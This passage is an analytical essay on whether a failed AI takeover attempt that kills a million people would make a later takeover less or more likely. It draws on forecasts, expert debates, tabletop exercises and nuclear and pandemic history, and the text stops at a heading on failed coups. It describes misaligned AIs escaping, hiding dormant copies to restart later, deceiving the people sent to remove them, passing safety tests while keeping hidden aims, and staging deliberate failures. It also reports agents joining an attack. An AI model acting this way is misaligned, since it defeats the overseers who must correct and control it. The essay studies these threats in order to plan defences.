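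*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) contains the forecasting question closest to the endpoint used here. The question is how likely it is that, by 2050, AI systems cause more than a million deaths that no human intended, and that a panel of experts then finds that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Because the deaths must be unintended, the question excludes most deliberate misuse. Its threshold is also a million deaths rather than hundreds of millions.

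In 2024, seven superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.8% that the AI disaster would occur and that experts would judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030. The chance of the AI disaster alone must be at least that high, since it includes cases in which experts don't judge such pathogens feasible. If both events happened, the forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 6%, up from just under 1%.

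The 2.8% isn't an estimate of failed takeover attempts either. It would include a power-grid AI that killed a million people by mistake if the world responded badly, and exclude a defeated takeover attempt that killed two million if governments learned enough from it. McCaslin and colleagues also caution against relying heavily on forecasts from so few people, whom they describe as relatively sceptical of AI risk. Two of the seven forecasters substantially raised their estimates of extinction risk between the first survey and this one, one of them from 1% to 4.2%, and those two changes were enough to move the group's average.

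As of October 2026, there appears to be no published forecast of how likely a failed takeover attempt is to kill a given number of people. Neither Metaculus nor the panel of AI experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly appears to have produced one. The question about a million deaths would need only two changes to provide such a forecast. Forecasters would have to estimate the chance that investigators find the AI was trying to take over, and they would have to count every case in which humans regain control, however well or badly they respond afterwards.

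## Could a failed attempt make a later takeover less likely?

The earlier calculation of repeated attempts assumed that a failed takeover attempt doesn't change the odds of the next one. That assumption is probably wrong if the failed attempt killed a million people. Governments and companies would have strong evidence that AI could turn on people, and they might use the time before another attempt to prevent it or make it harder.

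### How a failure could lead to safer AI

A failed attempt could make a later takeover less likely through what Carlsmith calls a corrective feedback loop, in which people respond to each serious incident by changing how they build and use AI. The loop starts with evidence that the danger is real. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, eight weeks of reading, forecasting and debate did little to bring sceptics and people concerned about AI risk closer together. The sceptics generally wanted real demonstrations of danger rather than theoretical arguments, and a failed takeover attempt would be a far more dramatic demonstration than any test.

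The Institute also asked about escalating incidents in which AI killed many people or did great damage. The concerned participants would have lowered their estimates of existential risk if these happened, apparently because they expected society to react.

If investigators then captured a working copy of the AI, they could reconstruct how it escaped, look for the training that gave it its aims, and test whether other models trained in the same way shared them. But an emergency response that destroyed the AI's computers might destroy the evidence too.

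Companies could meanwhile withdraw the model and closely related models. Carlsmith notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, don't take long. Laws and international agreements would take longer, but he expects sufficiently frightening failures to make possible some that would normally seem out of the question, such as global bans on certain automated systems. Countries have shown restraint before by avoiding human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. Carlsmith also says that in 1950 he would have predicted more use and spread of nuclear weapons by 2021 than occurred.

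Better defences could also deter other AIs. In the earlier example, trying now was worth 0.08 to the AI and waiting was worth 0.06. Suppose new defences halve its chance of success at both times. Trying now is then worth 0.04 and waiting is worth 0.03, so a peaceful alternative would prevent an attempt if it were worth more than 0.04, rather than more than 0.08 as before. If the defences halve only its current chance of success, waiting is still worth 0.06, and the AI may postpone its attempt. Defences that work only against today's AIs could therefore delay attempts without making them much less likely in the long run.

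Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, made a broader version of the optimistic case in 2020. He argued that if AI improves gradually and misalignment is a real problem, people should see signs of it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and presumably wouldn't keep building systems that failed in horrible and confusing ways. A failure that killed a million people would mean that early signs hadn't been enough to prevent a catastrophe, but the argument could still apply to the larger one that might follow.

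*Preparing for a warning shot*, an exploratory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also considers early warnings more likely than older AI safety writers assumed. They often expected AI to go quickly from seeming fine to defeating humanity. The post finds this less convincing because AI systems now have such uneven abilities and progress may be slow. It adds that almost nobody is working out what to do when a warning comes.

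### Carlsmith's three doubts

Carlsmith thinks relying on warnings is too optimistic, even if AI improves gradually. One reason is that recognising a problem doesn't solve it. Developers might correct an AI's behaviour but leave its aims unchanged. If they penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect, and might even help it learn which lies those are.

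*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument by comparing AI with spaceflight. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They understood the spacecraft well enough to fix it, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. The supplement argues that when an AI misbehaves, its developers cannot diagnose the fault this way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare.

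After a failed attempt, investigators might not quickly learn why the AI wanted power, but they could probably learn how it got out, which accounts it used and who ignored the alarms. That would help them stop another AI from succeeding by the same route, even if it had the same aims.

Carlsmith also worries that more capable systems may give fewer warnings, whether or not they are safe, because they better understand what their developers want to see and which attempts to gain power would fail. If AIs became better behaved after a failed attempt, people might conclude that they had solved the problem, or that the first AI had misbehaved only because it wasn't intelligent enough.

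Suppose there is a 50% chance that retraining has fixed an AI's aims, and a fixed AI always passes its safety tests. If the tests catch 90% of unfixed AIs, a pass raises the chance that the fix worked to about 91%. If the AI is capable enough that the tests catch only 10% of unfixed AIs, a pass raises it to about 53%. These numbers are invented, but they show why passing the tests would be less reassuring as AIs became more capable.

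Finally, some developers might press on despite the danger, because they think the risk is lower than others do or accept it for profit or power. Carlsmith expects that at some point nearly every cautious developer could know that existing systems were prone to seek power in some circumstances, and that people would use them anyway. This would pressure the cautious developers to do the same. Even a widely respected ban could fail. If ten developers each had a 95% chance of obeying it, and decided independently, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one broke it.

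Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on warming in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse. The comparison is weaker for a failed takeover attempt, as he partly acknowledges, because the harm from AI could be immediate and easier to trace. An executive who deploys a dangerous AI might also die because of it, whereas people who burn fossil fuels seldom suffer much of the harm themselves.

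Carlsmith raised these doubts mainly about warnings from fairly weak systems, such as lies or attempts to break out of a test environment. A failed takeover that killed a million people would probably do more to restrain reckless developers than to solve the technical problem. Researchers might gain money and political support, but they would still have to find a way to check a more capable AI's goals.

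### Would society respond well?

Soares is much more pessimistic, predicting in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that society would squander a warning from AI as it squanders other warnings. He points out that COVID-19 didn't lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Only a handful of academics stood to lose from a ban on that research, whereas enormous business interests support AI. He expects people in the industry to explain away a failure by saying the AI was too stupid to avoid the mistake.

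Carlsmith found the comparison with COVID-19 fairly compelling, but replied with a more extreme case in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before humans regain control, perhaps by turning off the entire internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. If the whole world knew what had happened, he could readily imagine research bans, close international coordination and countries threatening to bomb anyone who built a large enough computing cluster. He didn't expect people to respond by making the AI smarter.

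Soares conceded that such a disaster might change how people thought about AI, but he didn't expect one, because he still thought few AIs could do so much damage without killing everyone. The two therefore nearly agree about how people would respond to a disaster this large and obvious, and disagree mainly about whether an AI would fail in this way. A virus of disputed origin that killed a million people would do much less to change people's minds than Carlsmith's example, in which 50 million die and nobody doubts the cause.

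Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, so the book's supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, isn't an independent check on his view. It accepts that clearer warnings may come, but says that a superintelligent AI wouldn't give humans a chance to stop it at the last moment. Any disaster that people survived would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and they might not see it as evidence about superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they had to hurry to build a better AI for defence.

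According to the supplement, politicians could use even a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, as some in the US government used the September 11 attacks to pursue the war they already wanted in Iraq. This would require people in several governments to be ready before the disaster.

*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another forum post, makes the argument from personal experience. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning immediately, having already done most of the work by thinking for years about what such a system would mean for safety and regulation. The post says that several earlier warnings failed because even the experts disagreed about what was happening.

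### Eight tests for a useful warning

*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, the 2026 LessWrong post that separates a warning from the response to it, lists eight criteria for a warning that leads to effective action. The event must be likely to happen, and early enough for people to prevent something worse. It must be visceral, sudden, and unexpected enough to make people reconsider their beliefs. People must attribute it to AI, rightly or wrongly, and it must produce a backlash against further AI development. A workable policy must be ready, with people in a good position to promote it. The post doesn't grade individual events on this last criterion, because having a policy and promoters ready depends little on the type of event.

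According to the post, an AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but people probably wouldn't attribute it to AI. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and a virus designed with an AI's help might look no different from a natural one. The company that ran the AI might not have kept the relevant conversations, or might hide them. The attacker could also spread the work across several accounts, or use a model that no company monitors.

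A backlash would also be unlikely, because doctors and scientists would use AI to fight the pandemic, and that could become an argument for developing it faster. Governments might also be so busy with the disaster that they neglected AI policy while companies kept building stronger systems.

Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure do better on some criteria and worse on others. They are already happening, and people would feel a long interruption to power or fuel supplies. AI involvement may be relatively easy to detect, for example if the attacker changes code faster than a person could. But attacks might get worse so gradually that people get used to them, and after years of warnings, only an unusually severe attack would be a surprise. According to the post, most of the backlash would probably turn into support for AI-based defence or anger at the hostile country behind the attack, though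 people might eventually lose patience if the defences kept failing.

The post concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an adequate response, and argues that governments should not wait for one. It supports an immediate halt to frontier AI development, which is a reason to stress how warnings can fail, but most of its specific objections are sound.

It leaves autonomous rogue AI for future work. The next table applies the paper's criteria to a failed takeover attempt that kills at least a million people. The judgements are this reference's own, and nobody has tested them.

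| Criterion | Failed takeover attempt | Compared with misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Unknown, with no published forecast | Weaker, since people already misuse AI |
| Timely | Doubtful, as stronger AIs may soon follow | Weaker |
| Visceral | Yes | Similar to a pandemic |
| Sudden | Probably | Similar to a pandemic |
| Unexpected | Yes, unless smaller incidents have dulled the shock | Stronger than a cyberattack |
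| Attributed to AI | Probably, if the AI fights openly | Stronger, especially than a pandemic |
| Produces a backlash | Probably | Stronger |
| Ready policy | Depends on earlier preparation | The same |

Attribution should be easier if the AI locks people out of computers, copies itself and resists removal, because many engineers would see it happen. An AI that secretly released a virus could be as hard to identify as a human attacker. The criterion requires only that people blame AI, which takes much less evidence than proving that the AI was trying to take over. But governments would need to know whose plan it was to choose the right response. If they thought a hacker or a foreign state had given the orders, they might restrict access to AI and leave its training unchanged.

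*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the clearest evidence would be a model bypassing security in a way that only makes sense if it is misaligned and trying to escape. It warns that milder versions could look harmless, and that AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way before any model is capable of the convincing version.

A failed attempt would probably cause a stronger backlash than misuse of AI because there would be no terrorist or enemy government to take most of the blame. People would also be less willing to accept more AI as the solution. However, if other AIs had helped defeat the attacker, their developers could present them as essential protection. And if most of the deaths came from a power shutdown, many survivors might blame the officials who ordered it.

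The biggest problem is that the warning may come too late. An AI that nearly takes over the world is probably not much weaker than one that could succeed. If developers could build the stronger AI within a year, a treaty that took three years to negotiate would be too late, although an emergency halt to training might still work. This is why Carlsmith prefers early warnings. But an early attempt by a weak AI is less likely to kill many people, and so less likely to convince anyone of the danger.

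The probabilities of the eight criteria shouldn't simply be multiplied, because a million deaths would make several of them true together. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all eight would be only 17%. A useful response might also build up over several events, which the post considers possible.

### Which responses would prevent a takeover?

A government could react strongly to a failed attempt and still do little to prevent the next one. Carlsmith says an adequate response would probably have to address at least one underlying cause: the difficulty of making AI safe, the incentives to deploy it anyway, or the number of people in a position to take the risk. Research into how the AI that made the attempt was trained addresses the difficulty of making AI safe. Legal liability addresses the incentives, and strict limits on who can train powerful models address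 the number of people.

Other responses would mainly limit the damage. Stocks of food, protective equipment and vaccines could save many lives in another attack but wouldn't stop developers from building the AI that carried it out. Retraining a model until it passed the old tests might neither limit the damage nor stop developers from building such an AI. The next table uses the worked example's invented figures to compare responses that each halve one of the probabilities for a later attempt.

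| Response | What it halves | Later takeover risk | Later risk of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Halt to training stronger AIs | Chance of an attempt | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Better security and monitoring | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Emergency supplies | Chance that a failure kills a million people | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Preparing for disasters can also make takeover harder, though not necessarily. Air filtration that stopped a virus from spreading would save lives and take away one of the AI's weapons, and backup power would make an early shutdown easier to order.

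Even a good response would barely reduce the overall risk if it came only after mass deaths. With the earlier odds and a maximum of three attempts, the chance of a takeover is 4.9%. If the first failure that kills a million people halved the chance that each later attempt succeeds, and other failures changed nothing, the chance of a takeover would fall only to 4.7%, because just one failure in ten is that deadly. If the first failure of any kind had the same effect, the chance of a takeover would fall to 3.5%.

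## Could a failed attempt make a later takeover more likely?

A failed takeover attempt could also leave humans in a worse position. The AI might survive in hiding, the disaster might weaken the institutions that have to stop the next attempt, and frightened governments might hurry to build stronger AI for protection. All of this could happen even if nearly everyone took the warning seriously.

### Copies that survive

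Engineers could stop an AI from doing further harm without destroying every copy of it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that prepares for defeat by leaving dormant copies on ordinary devices. These copies restart once news reports or messages suggest that governments are lifting the emergency restrictions, and the AI tries again, using what it learned from its earlier failure. Even an AI that made no preparations might restart automatically when people restored power and networks. An AI that was contained but still running might deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it.

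The remedy is to remove every copy before lifting the restrictions, but it's hard to prove that none are left. Suppose there is a 50% chance that copies remain, and a search would find them 80% of the time if they did. If the search finds nothing, the chance that copies remain is still about 17%. A second, independent search that found nothing would lower this to about 4%, but a search that used the same methods would probably miss the same copies. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted diagnostic mode. Replacing the computers and networks would give nearly complete confidence, but it would prolong the shutdown.

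Players in a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., concluded that they had lost because copies of an AI survived a shutdown. The exercise was based on *AI 2027*, a detailed story about rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo co-wrote. According to one participant, the players included well-known AI thinkers and people with senior government experience. The AI went rogue so conspicuously that nobody could miss the warning, and the players shut AI down internationally by unplugging the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers. Most of the players agreed at the end that it would probably find a way to expand its power.

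This is weak evidence about what would really happen. The players judged that the AI would win, but the game ended before anyone could find out, so Sienicki and Sienicki's warning that a slow recovery doesn't prove a permanent loss applies here too. The players' judgement also depended on what they and the scenario's writers already believed about superintelligence. The evidence comes from a single game, known from one participant's short account.

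Other exercises provide better evidence about how people make decisions. Smith and colleagues ran theirs four times and published a report on the results. *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the organisers varied what the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which a single game without a comparison group could not have shown.

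But even a randomised game can't show whether a hidden AI would defeat humanity, because the organisers or players have to decide that themselves. Many exercises have purposes other than predicting the winner. RAND uses its series to study how the United States should prepare for advanced AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions designed to help senior German, Dutch and French officials engage with AI risks.

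The Washington game is more useful as a warning about timing. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that detection should count as timely only if an effective response is still possible. By that standard, the players detected the AI too late or acted too slowly, although they eventually took the most drastic step available. Governments could test this weakness directly by measuring how long it takes to isolate a data centre or get several countries to agree on a shutdown.

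### A weaker society

A disaster that killed a million people could leave governments with fewer staff, damaged equipment and less public trust. Gruetzemacher warns that even incidents too mild to justify restrictions on infrastructure could damage institutions enough to make the next response harder. He also thinks a recovery would be inadequate if it restored services but concentrated power or closed off future options. If a few officials kept their emergency powers, for example, a later AI would need to deceive fewer people.

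The damage could also set back AI. A misaligned AI needs power stations, data centres and chip factories, and so do the companies that might train its successor. If these took ten years to rebuild, a later takeover might become less likely for a while, even with weaker governments. The risk would depend on whether AI companies or regulators recovered first. If companies restored their computers in one year and regulators took three to restore their oversight, new AIs would face unusually weak supervision for two years.

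Governments could reduce this danger by allowing large data centres to be restored only if oversight is working. They could also keep essential records, communications and shutdown controls on systems that an AI attack would be unlikely to reach.

Gruetzemacher expects preparations like these to deter some AIs by making a takeover harder to plan, provided that the threat of a shutdown is credible. A failed attempt could make that threat more or less credible. Leaders who had ordered one shutdown would have shown they were willing to do so, but if it had killed two million people, their successors might refuse to order another.

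### Other AIs that were waiting

Carlsmith points out that a misaligned AI that was biding its time might act if other misaligned AIs disrupted civilisation badly enough. One failed attempt could therefore prompt another by an AI that had no part in the first.

The earlier calculation about waiting shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of success if it tries now, and it values waiting at 0.06 and never trying at 0.10, so it cooperates. Then another AI's failed attack disables much of the monitoring that keeps the first AI in check, raising the first AI's chance of success to 12%. It now has reason to try, although it would still fail 88% of the time.

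A strong human response could also push the AI towards attempting a takeover. If companies announced that they would inspect and retrain every model, the AI would be less likely to keep its aims, so waiting would be worth less to it. If they also took away its freedoms, cooperation would be worth less too. Suppose the value of waiting fell to 0.02 and that of cooperation to 0.04. The AI would then attempt a takeover even if the earlier attack had done no damage to human defences and its chance of success were still 5%.

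Companies could reduce this risk by isolating their other capable models before announcing any plans for them. They could also keep their promises to AIs that cooperated, so that cooperation remained worthwhile. Better defences would help if they reduced an AI's chance of a successful takeover enough to outweigh the crackdown's effect of making its alternatives worse.

Other AIs might join an attack, since OpenAI's agents readily joined the one on Hugging Face.

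### A race to build AI for defence

Governments that had just survived an attack might decide they needed stronger AI to protect themselves, especially if each suspected another country of causing it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to AGI as a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything. In the model, a warning shot has little effect unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. It can convince them that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, but they would still lose almost everything by coming second.

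The warning shot speeds up the race if each side believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose a country thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, its rival's has a 30% chance, and only the winner of the race will deploy one. If the country counts a disaster as a loss of 100, winning reduces its expected loss by 20, from 30 to 10. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 200 after a failed takeover attempt, winning reduces its expected loss by 40, so it has a stronger incentive to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also cites work by Growiec and Prettner (2025), in which people who see a larger existential threat become more impatient and so have less incentive to reduce it.

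But a failed attempt could also change a country's view of its own AI. If the country now gave both AIs a 40% chance of causing a disaster, winning the race would no longer make it safer. An agreement that stopped both sides would save it 80, although it would give up whatever it hoped to gain by winning. The race is therefore most likely to speed up if leaders blame the attack on a careless foreign company, and most likely to slow if they think their own country's AI could have done the same. Sharing evidence about what went wrong could help, as could inspections that let each country check whether the other had stopped.

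The players in the Washington exercise ran into the opposite problem when they shut everything down, because they also switched off the AIs that might have been able to compete with the one in hiding. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that AIs on the human side could copy whatever strategies a rogue AI used. If he is right, the side with more resources should usually have the advantage, and humans would lose much of theirs by switching off their own AIs.

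The assumption depends on the defending AIs being aligned, and after a failed attempt people would have good reason to doubt that. Humans might also have to let those AIs fight faster than anyone could supervise. If nobody could prove that the rogue AI was gone, governments might feel they had to keep building stronger defenders indefinitely, and each new defender could attempt a takeover itself.

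### Repairs that hide the problem

After a failed attempt, a company might retrain its model until it passed every test, and then trust it too much. Suppose retraining halves the chance that the model is misaligned, from 20% to 10%. Customers see the good test results and give the model more access to their systems, which raises a misaligned model's chance of taking over from 10% to 30%. The overall risk of takeover rises from 2% to 3%, even though the model is less likely to be misaligned.

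Removing the obvious offenders after a failed attempt could also leave models that are more dangerous on average, but it would not by itself increase the total risk of a takeover. Suppose there are ten misaligned models, six of them rash and four patient. Each rash model has a 0.1% chance of eventually taking over, and each patient one has a 1% chance, so the combined risk is about 4.6%. If a failed attempt leads companies to find and remove five of the rash models, the risk falls to about 4.1%.

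The danger comes from their replacements. If one of the five is misaligned and patient, the total rises to about 5.1%, and if all five are, it rises to about 9.1%. This could happen if companies trained the replacements in much the same way and rejected only those that misbehaved openly.

An AI could even fail on purpose. It might stage a clumsy takeover attempt and stop when engineers applied a weak safety technique, so that they would trust the technique with stronger models. Or it might first hide copies of itself elsewhere and then cause a scare that led governments to shut down its competitors. Both plans would be very risky for the AI, because it would have to predict how people would respond, and they might investigate it more closely. Deliberate failures seem much less likely than unintentional ones, but investigators should still be wary of any lesson the AI could have arranged for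 them to learn.

Companies could guard against false confidence in a repaired model by training a model to hide bad aims, then seeing whether testers who hadn't been told about them could find them. If the testers failed, a clean result on the repaired model would be only weak evidence that it was safe. Companies could also limit the repaired model's access until they had evidence of its safety that didn't come from the tests used to retrain it.

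### Separating evidence from effect

A failed attempt is evidence about how dangerous AI systems already were, and it also changes what happens next. An observer could therefore reasonably become more worried after an attempt that had in fact made a later takeover less likely.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that current methods produce dangerous AIs. If the risk of takeover is 20% when they do and 2% when they don't, the observer's overall estimate is 11%. Suppose also that the chance of a failed attempt is 10% if the AIs are dangerous and 1% if they aren't. After seeing one, the observer should be about 91% confident that the AIs are dangerous, which raises the estimated risk of takeover to 18.4%. If people then respond well enough to cut the risk by a quarter, it falls to 13.8%, still above the original 11%.

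To find the effect of the failed attempt, the observer should compare 13.8% with 18.4%, the risk in a world with the same AI systems and no failed attempt. In that world, the AI that would have made the attempt is still at large and might try later, when it is stronger. Comparing 13.8% with 11% makes the attempt look harmful, but 11% was the estimate of someone who didn't yet know how dangerous the AIs were.

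By the same comparison, the conspicuous warning in the Washington exercise may have helped the players even though they lost. Without it, the same AI would have kept its servers as well as its hiding places.

Forecasts rarely separate evidence from effect. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report on the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, asked participants how escalating incidents of AI-caused harm by 2030 would affect their estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100. They asked about such incidents twice, once for a quick forecast that took up to ten minutes and once for a longer one. These are the median answers:

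| Group and type of forecast | Risk if the incidents happen | Risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, longer forecast | 17% | 23.4% |
| Concerned, quick forecast | 37% | 23.3% |
| Sceptics, longer forecast | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Sceptics, quick forecast | 0.32% | 0.1% |

In the longer forecasts, the incidents would make the sceptics more worried and the concerned group less worried, perhaps because the concerned group already believed that AI was dangerous. But in the quick forecast, the incidents would make the concerned group more worried, and each group had only 11 people. Their answers also cover only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, so they leave out takeovers that most people survive.

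The last two columns also don't describe worlds with the same AI systems. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants took account of everything the incidents would reveal about the world, so the researchers don't draw conclusions about whether the incidents themselves would help. They also calculated the last column from participants' other answers instead of asking for it directly. In the longer forecast, the median concerned participant gave the incidents a 5% chance of happening, so that participant already expected a world without them.

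The type of incident may matter too. McCaslin and colleagues asked experts about a warning shot without deaths, in which AI systems might freeze many people's assets for over a year or prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if something like this happened by 2030. Perhaps they expected a weaker public reaction than to mass deaths. But only four to six experts answered each question, and their answers also combine what an incident would reveal about the risk with how it would change the risk.

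A failed attempt could also be reassuring evidence. Someone who had expected the first serious attempt to succeed would learn that humans could defeat at least one AI. Their estimate of the risk of takeover might fall even if the attempt had badly damaged society and made a later takeover more likely.

### How likely must a good response be?

A simple model can combine the dangers in this section with the benefits of a good response. It uses four probabilities:

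- r0 is the risk of a later takeover in a world with the same AI systems but no failed attempt.
- r1 is the later risk if people respond well to a failed attempt.
- r2 is the later risk if they respond badly.
- w is the chance that they respond well.

After a failed attempt, the average later risk is w × r1 + (1 − w) × r2. This is lower than r0 if

**w × (r0 − r1) > (1 − w) × (r2 − r0)**

The left side is the expected benefit of a good response, and the right side is the expected harm of a bad one. Suppose r0 is 10%, r1 is 5% and r2 is 13%. A good response then removes five percentage points of risk, and a bad one adds three. The event lowers later risk if w is above 37.5%. If w is 50%, the later risk falls to 9%, and if w is 25%, it rises to 11%.

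These figures are invented, and the break-even point is sensitive to them. The next table keeps r0 at 10%.

| Later risk after a good response (r1) | Later risk after a bad response (r2) | w must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 17% |
| 5% | 13% | 37.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 67% |
| 2% | 13% | 27% |
| 8% | 13% | 60% |

If a bad response to a failed attempt would only waste the warning, even a small chance of a good response means the attempt makes a later takeover less likely overall. A good response has to be much more likely for this to hold if a bad one would start an AI race or leave copies of the AI in place. A response counts as good only if it reduces the chance of takeover, no matter how decisive it looks.

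People might also respond in a way that leaves later risk unchanged. Suppose there is a 50% chance of this, a 20% chance of a good response and a 30% chance of a bad one. With the original figures, the good response lowers the average risk by 1 point and the bad one raises it by 0.9. The event therefore slightly lowers later risk on average, even though w is only 20%. With three possible responses, the event lowers average risk if a good response is more than 60% as likely as a bad one.

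Nobody has measured w. One respondent in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* thinks it plausible that warnings about AI won't work much better than warnings about pandemics. That would suggest a low w, though preparing in advance could raise it.

### What would a larger death toll change?

More deaths could make a good response more likely, because the danger would be harder to deny. They could also make a bad response more harmful, because a badly damaged society would be less able to resist another attempt. Beyond some number of deaths, the chance of a good response might fall, since governments would be struggling to keep people fed. The next table illustrates this pattern with invented figures, with r0 at 10% and r1 at 5%.

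| Deaths | Chance of a good response (w) | Later risk after a bad response (r2) | w needed to break even | Average later risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 11% | 17% | 9.8% |
| 1 million | 45% | 13% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 100 million | 60% | 18% | 62% | 10.2% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 25% | 75% | 15% |

In this example, a good response is most likely after 100 million deaths, but the later risk is still higher than without the event. The table may understate the later risk after the largest disasters, because r1 would probably rise with the death toll as well. After a billion deaths, even sensible leaders might not have the staff or equipment to enforce a ban on training powerful AI.

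Even if the average risk of a later takeover fell, that would not make the deaths from the failed attempt acceptable. The model measures only the chance of a later takeover, so it leaves those deaths out. Someone might include them and still find a net benefit. With eight billion people alive, and Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill half of them on average, lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would prevent 40 million expected deaths, far more than the million in the failed attempt.

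However, the calculation depends on w, which nobody knows. If w were 25% instead of 50%, the event would add 40 million expected deaths to the million it had already caused. The benefit would come entirely from the response, and governments could restrict dangerous training, improve security and negotiate inspections without waiting for anyone to die. Many people would also reject that saving others in the future can justify killing people who never agreed to the exchange. If the public learned that officials had let an attack go ahead in the hope that it would be a useful warning, the loss of trust could make a good response much less likely.

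## What did past disasters and the AI incidents of 2026 lead to?

Nobody has seen how people respond to a failed AI takeover attempt, so evidence about the chance of a good response must come from other events. Nuclear accidents show whether accidents can lead people to restrict a technology. COVID-19 shows whether mass death leads to prevention, and failed coups show whether a defeated bid for power tends to be followed by another. The AI incidents of 2026 are the most similar in subject, but they were far less harmful than any of these.

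### Nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from a reactor. Operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear rise in cancer deaths among people living nearby.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year, and by December the electricity companies had set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. American companies then ordered no new reactors for about three decades, but orders had already collapsed before the accident because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs had risen. The accident is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a harmless warning can restrain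 a technology. Companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 until the accident, but they also finished dozens of older projects, so the number of working reactors in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to about 110 in 1990.

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was much worse. It killed about 30 people within months, and a group of UN agencies and governments later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people most exposed. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990, but France kept building new ones. The Soviet Union had restarted Chernobyl's other three reactors by the end of 1987, and the last of them ran until 2000.

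In *Measuring the Impact of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2014), the economist Zsuzsanna Csereklyei compared reactor construction in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She found that Chernobyl, the deadlier accident, reduced construction starts worldwide, but Three Mile Island did not. She also found that Chernobyl's effect wore off over time in some groups of countries.

After the Chernobyl explosion in 1986, governments were quickest to agree on sharing information. The Soviet authorities said nothing in public for two days, until monitors in Sweden picked up the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report accidents whose radiation could cross a border. They did not adopt one on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994.

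Both accidents killed far fewer than a million people, so a failed takeover attempt that killed a million might have a stronger effect. But AI would be harder to restrain than nuclear power in some ways. A reactor takes years to build and is easy to find, whereas someone can copy an AI model in hours and hide it. Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas instead, but a country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute and would worry about rivals that kept theirs.

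### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Scientists had vaccines ready for use within a year, but governments have been much slower to prepare for the next pandemic. WHO members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left one of the hardest questions to a later annex: how countries should share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines made from them. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, stayed out of the agreement.

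A much smaller outbreak had led South Korea to prepare better. In 2015 MERS, also caused by a coronavirus, killed 38 people there. The government then changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency, and in early 2020 South Korea was testing widely for COVID-19 while many richer countries struggled to start. South Korean officials had recently seen their own system fail, and the remedy was cheap and within their power. A worldwide agreement, by contrast, needs the consent of governments with very different interests, however many people have died.

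Soares used gain-of-function research as his example of a wasted warning, but its history in the United States only partly supports him. In 2014 the US government paused funding for some of these experiments after accidents at federal laboratories, even though the accidents killed nobody. It lifted the pause in 2017 and relied on case-by-case reviews instead. COVID-19 then killed millions of people, but the government did not halt funding for dangerous experiments of this kind again until a presidential order in May 2025, about five years after the pandemic began.

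COVID-19 is a weaker guide to what would follow a disaster involving an openly hostile AI, because the AI's role would be harder to dispute. The comparison is also limited because pandemics would occur even if every laboratory closed.

### Failed coups

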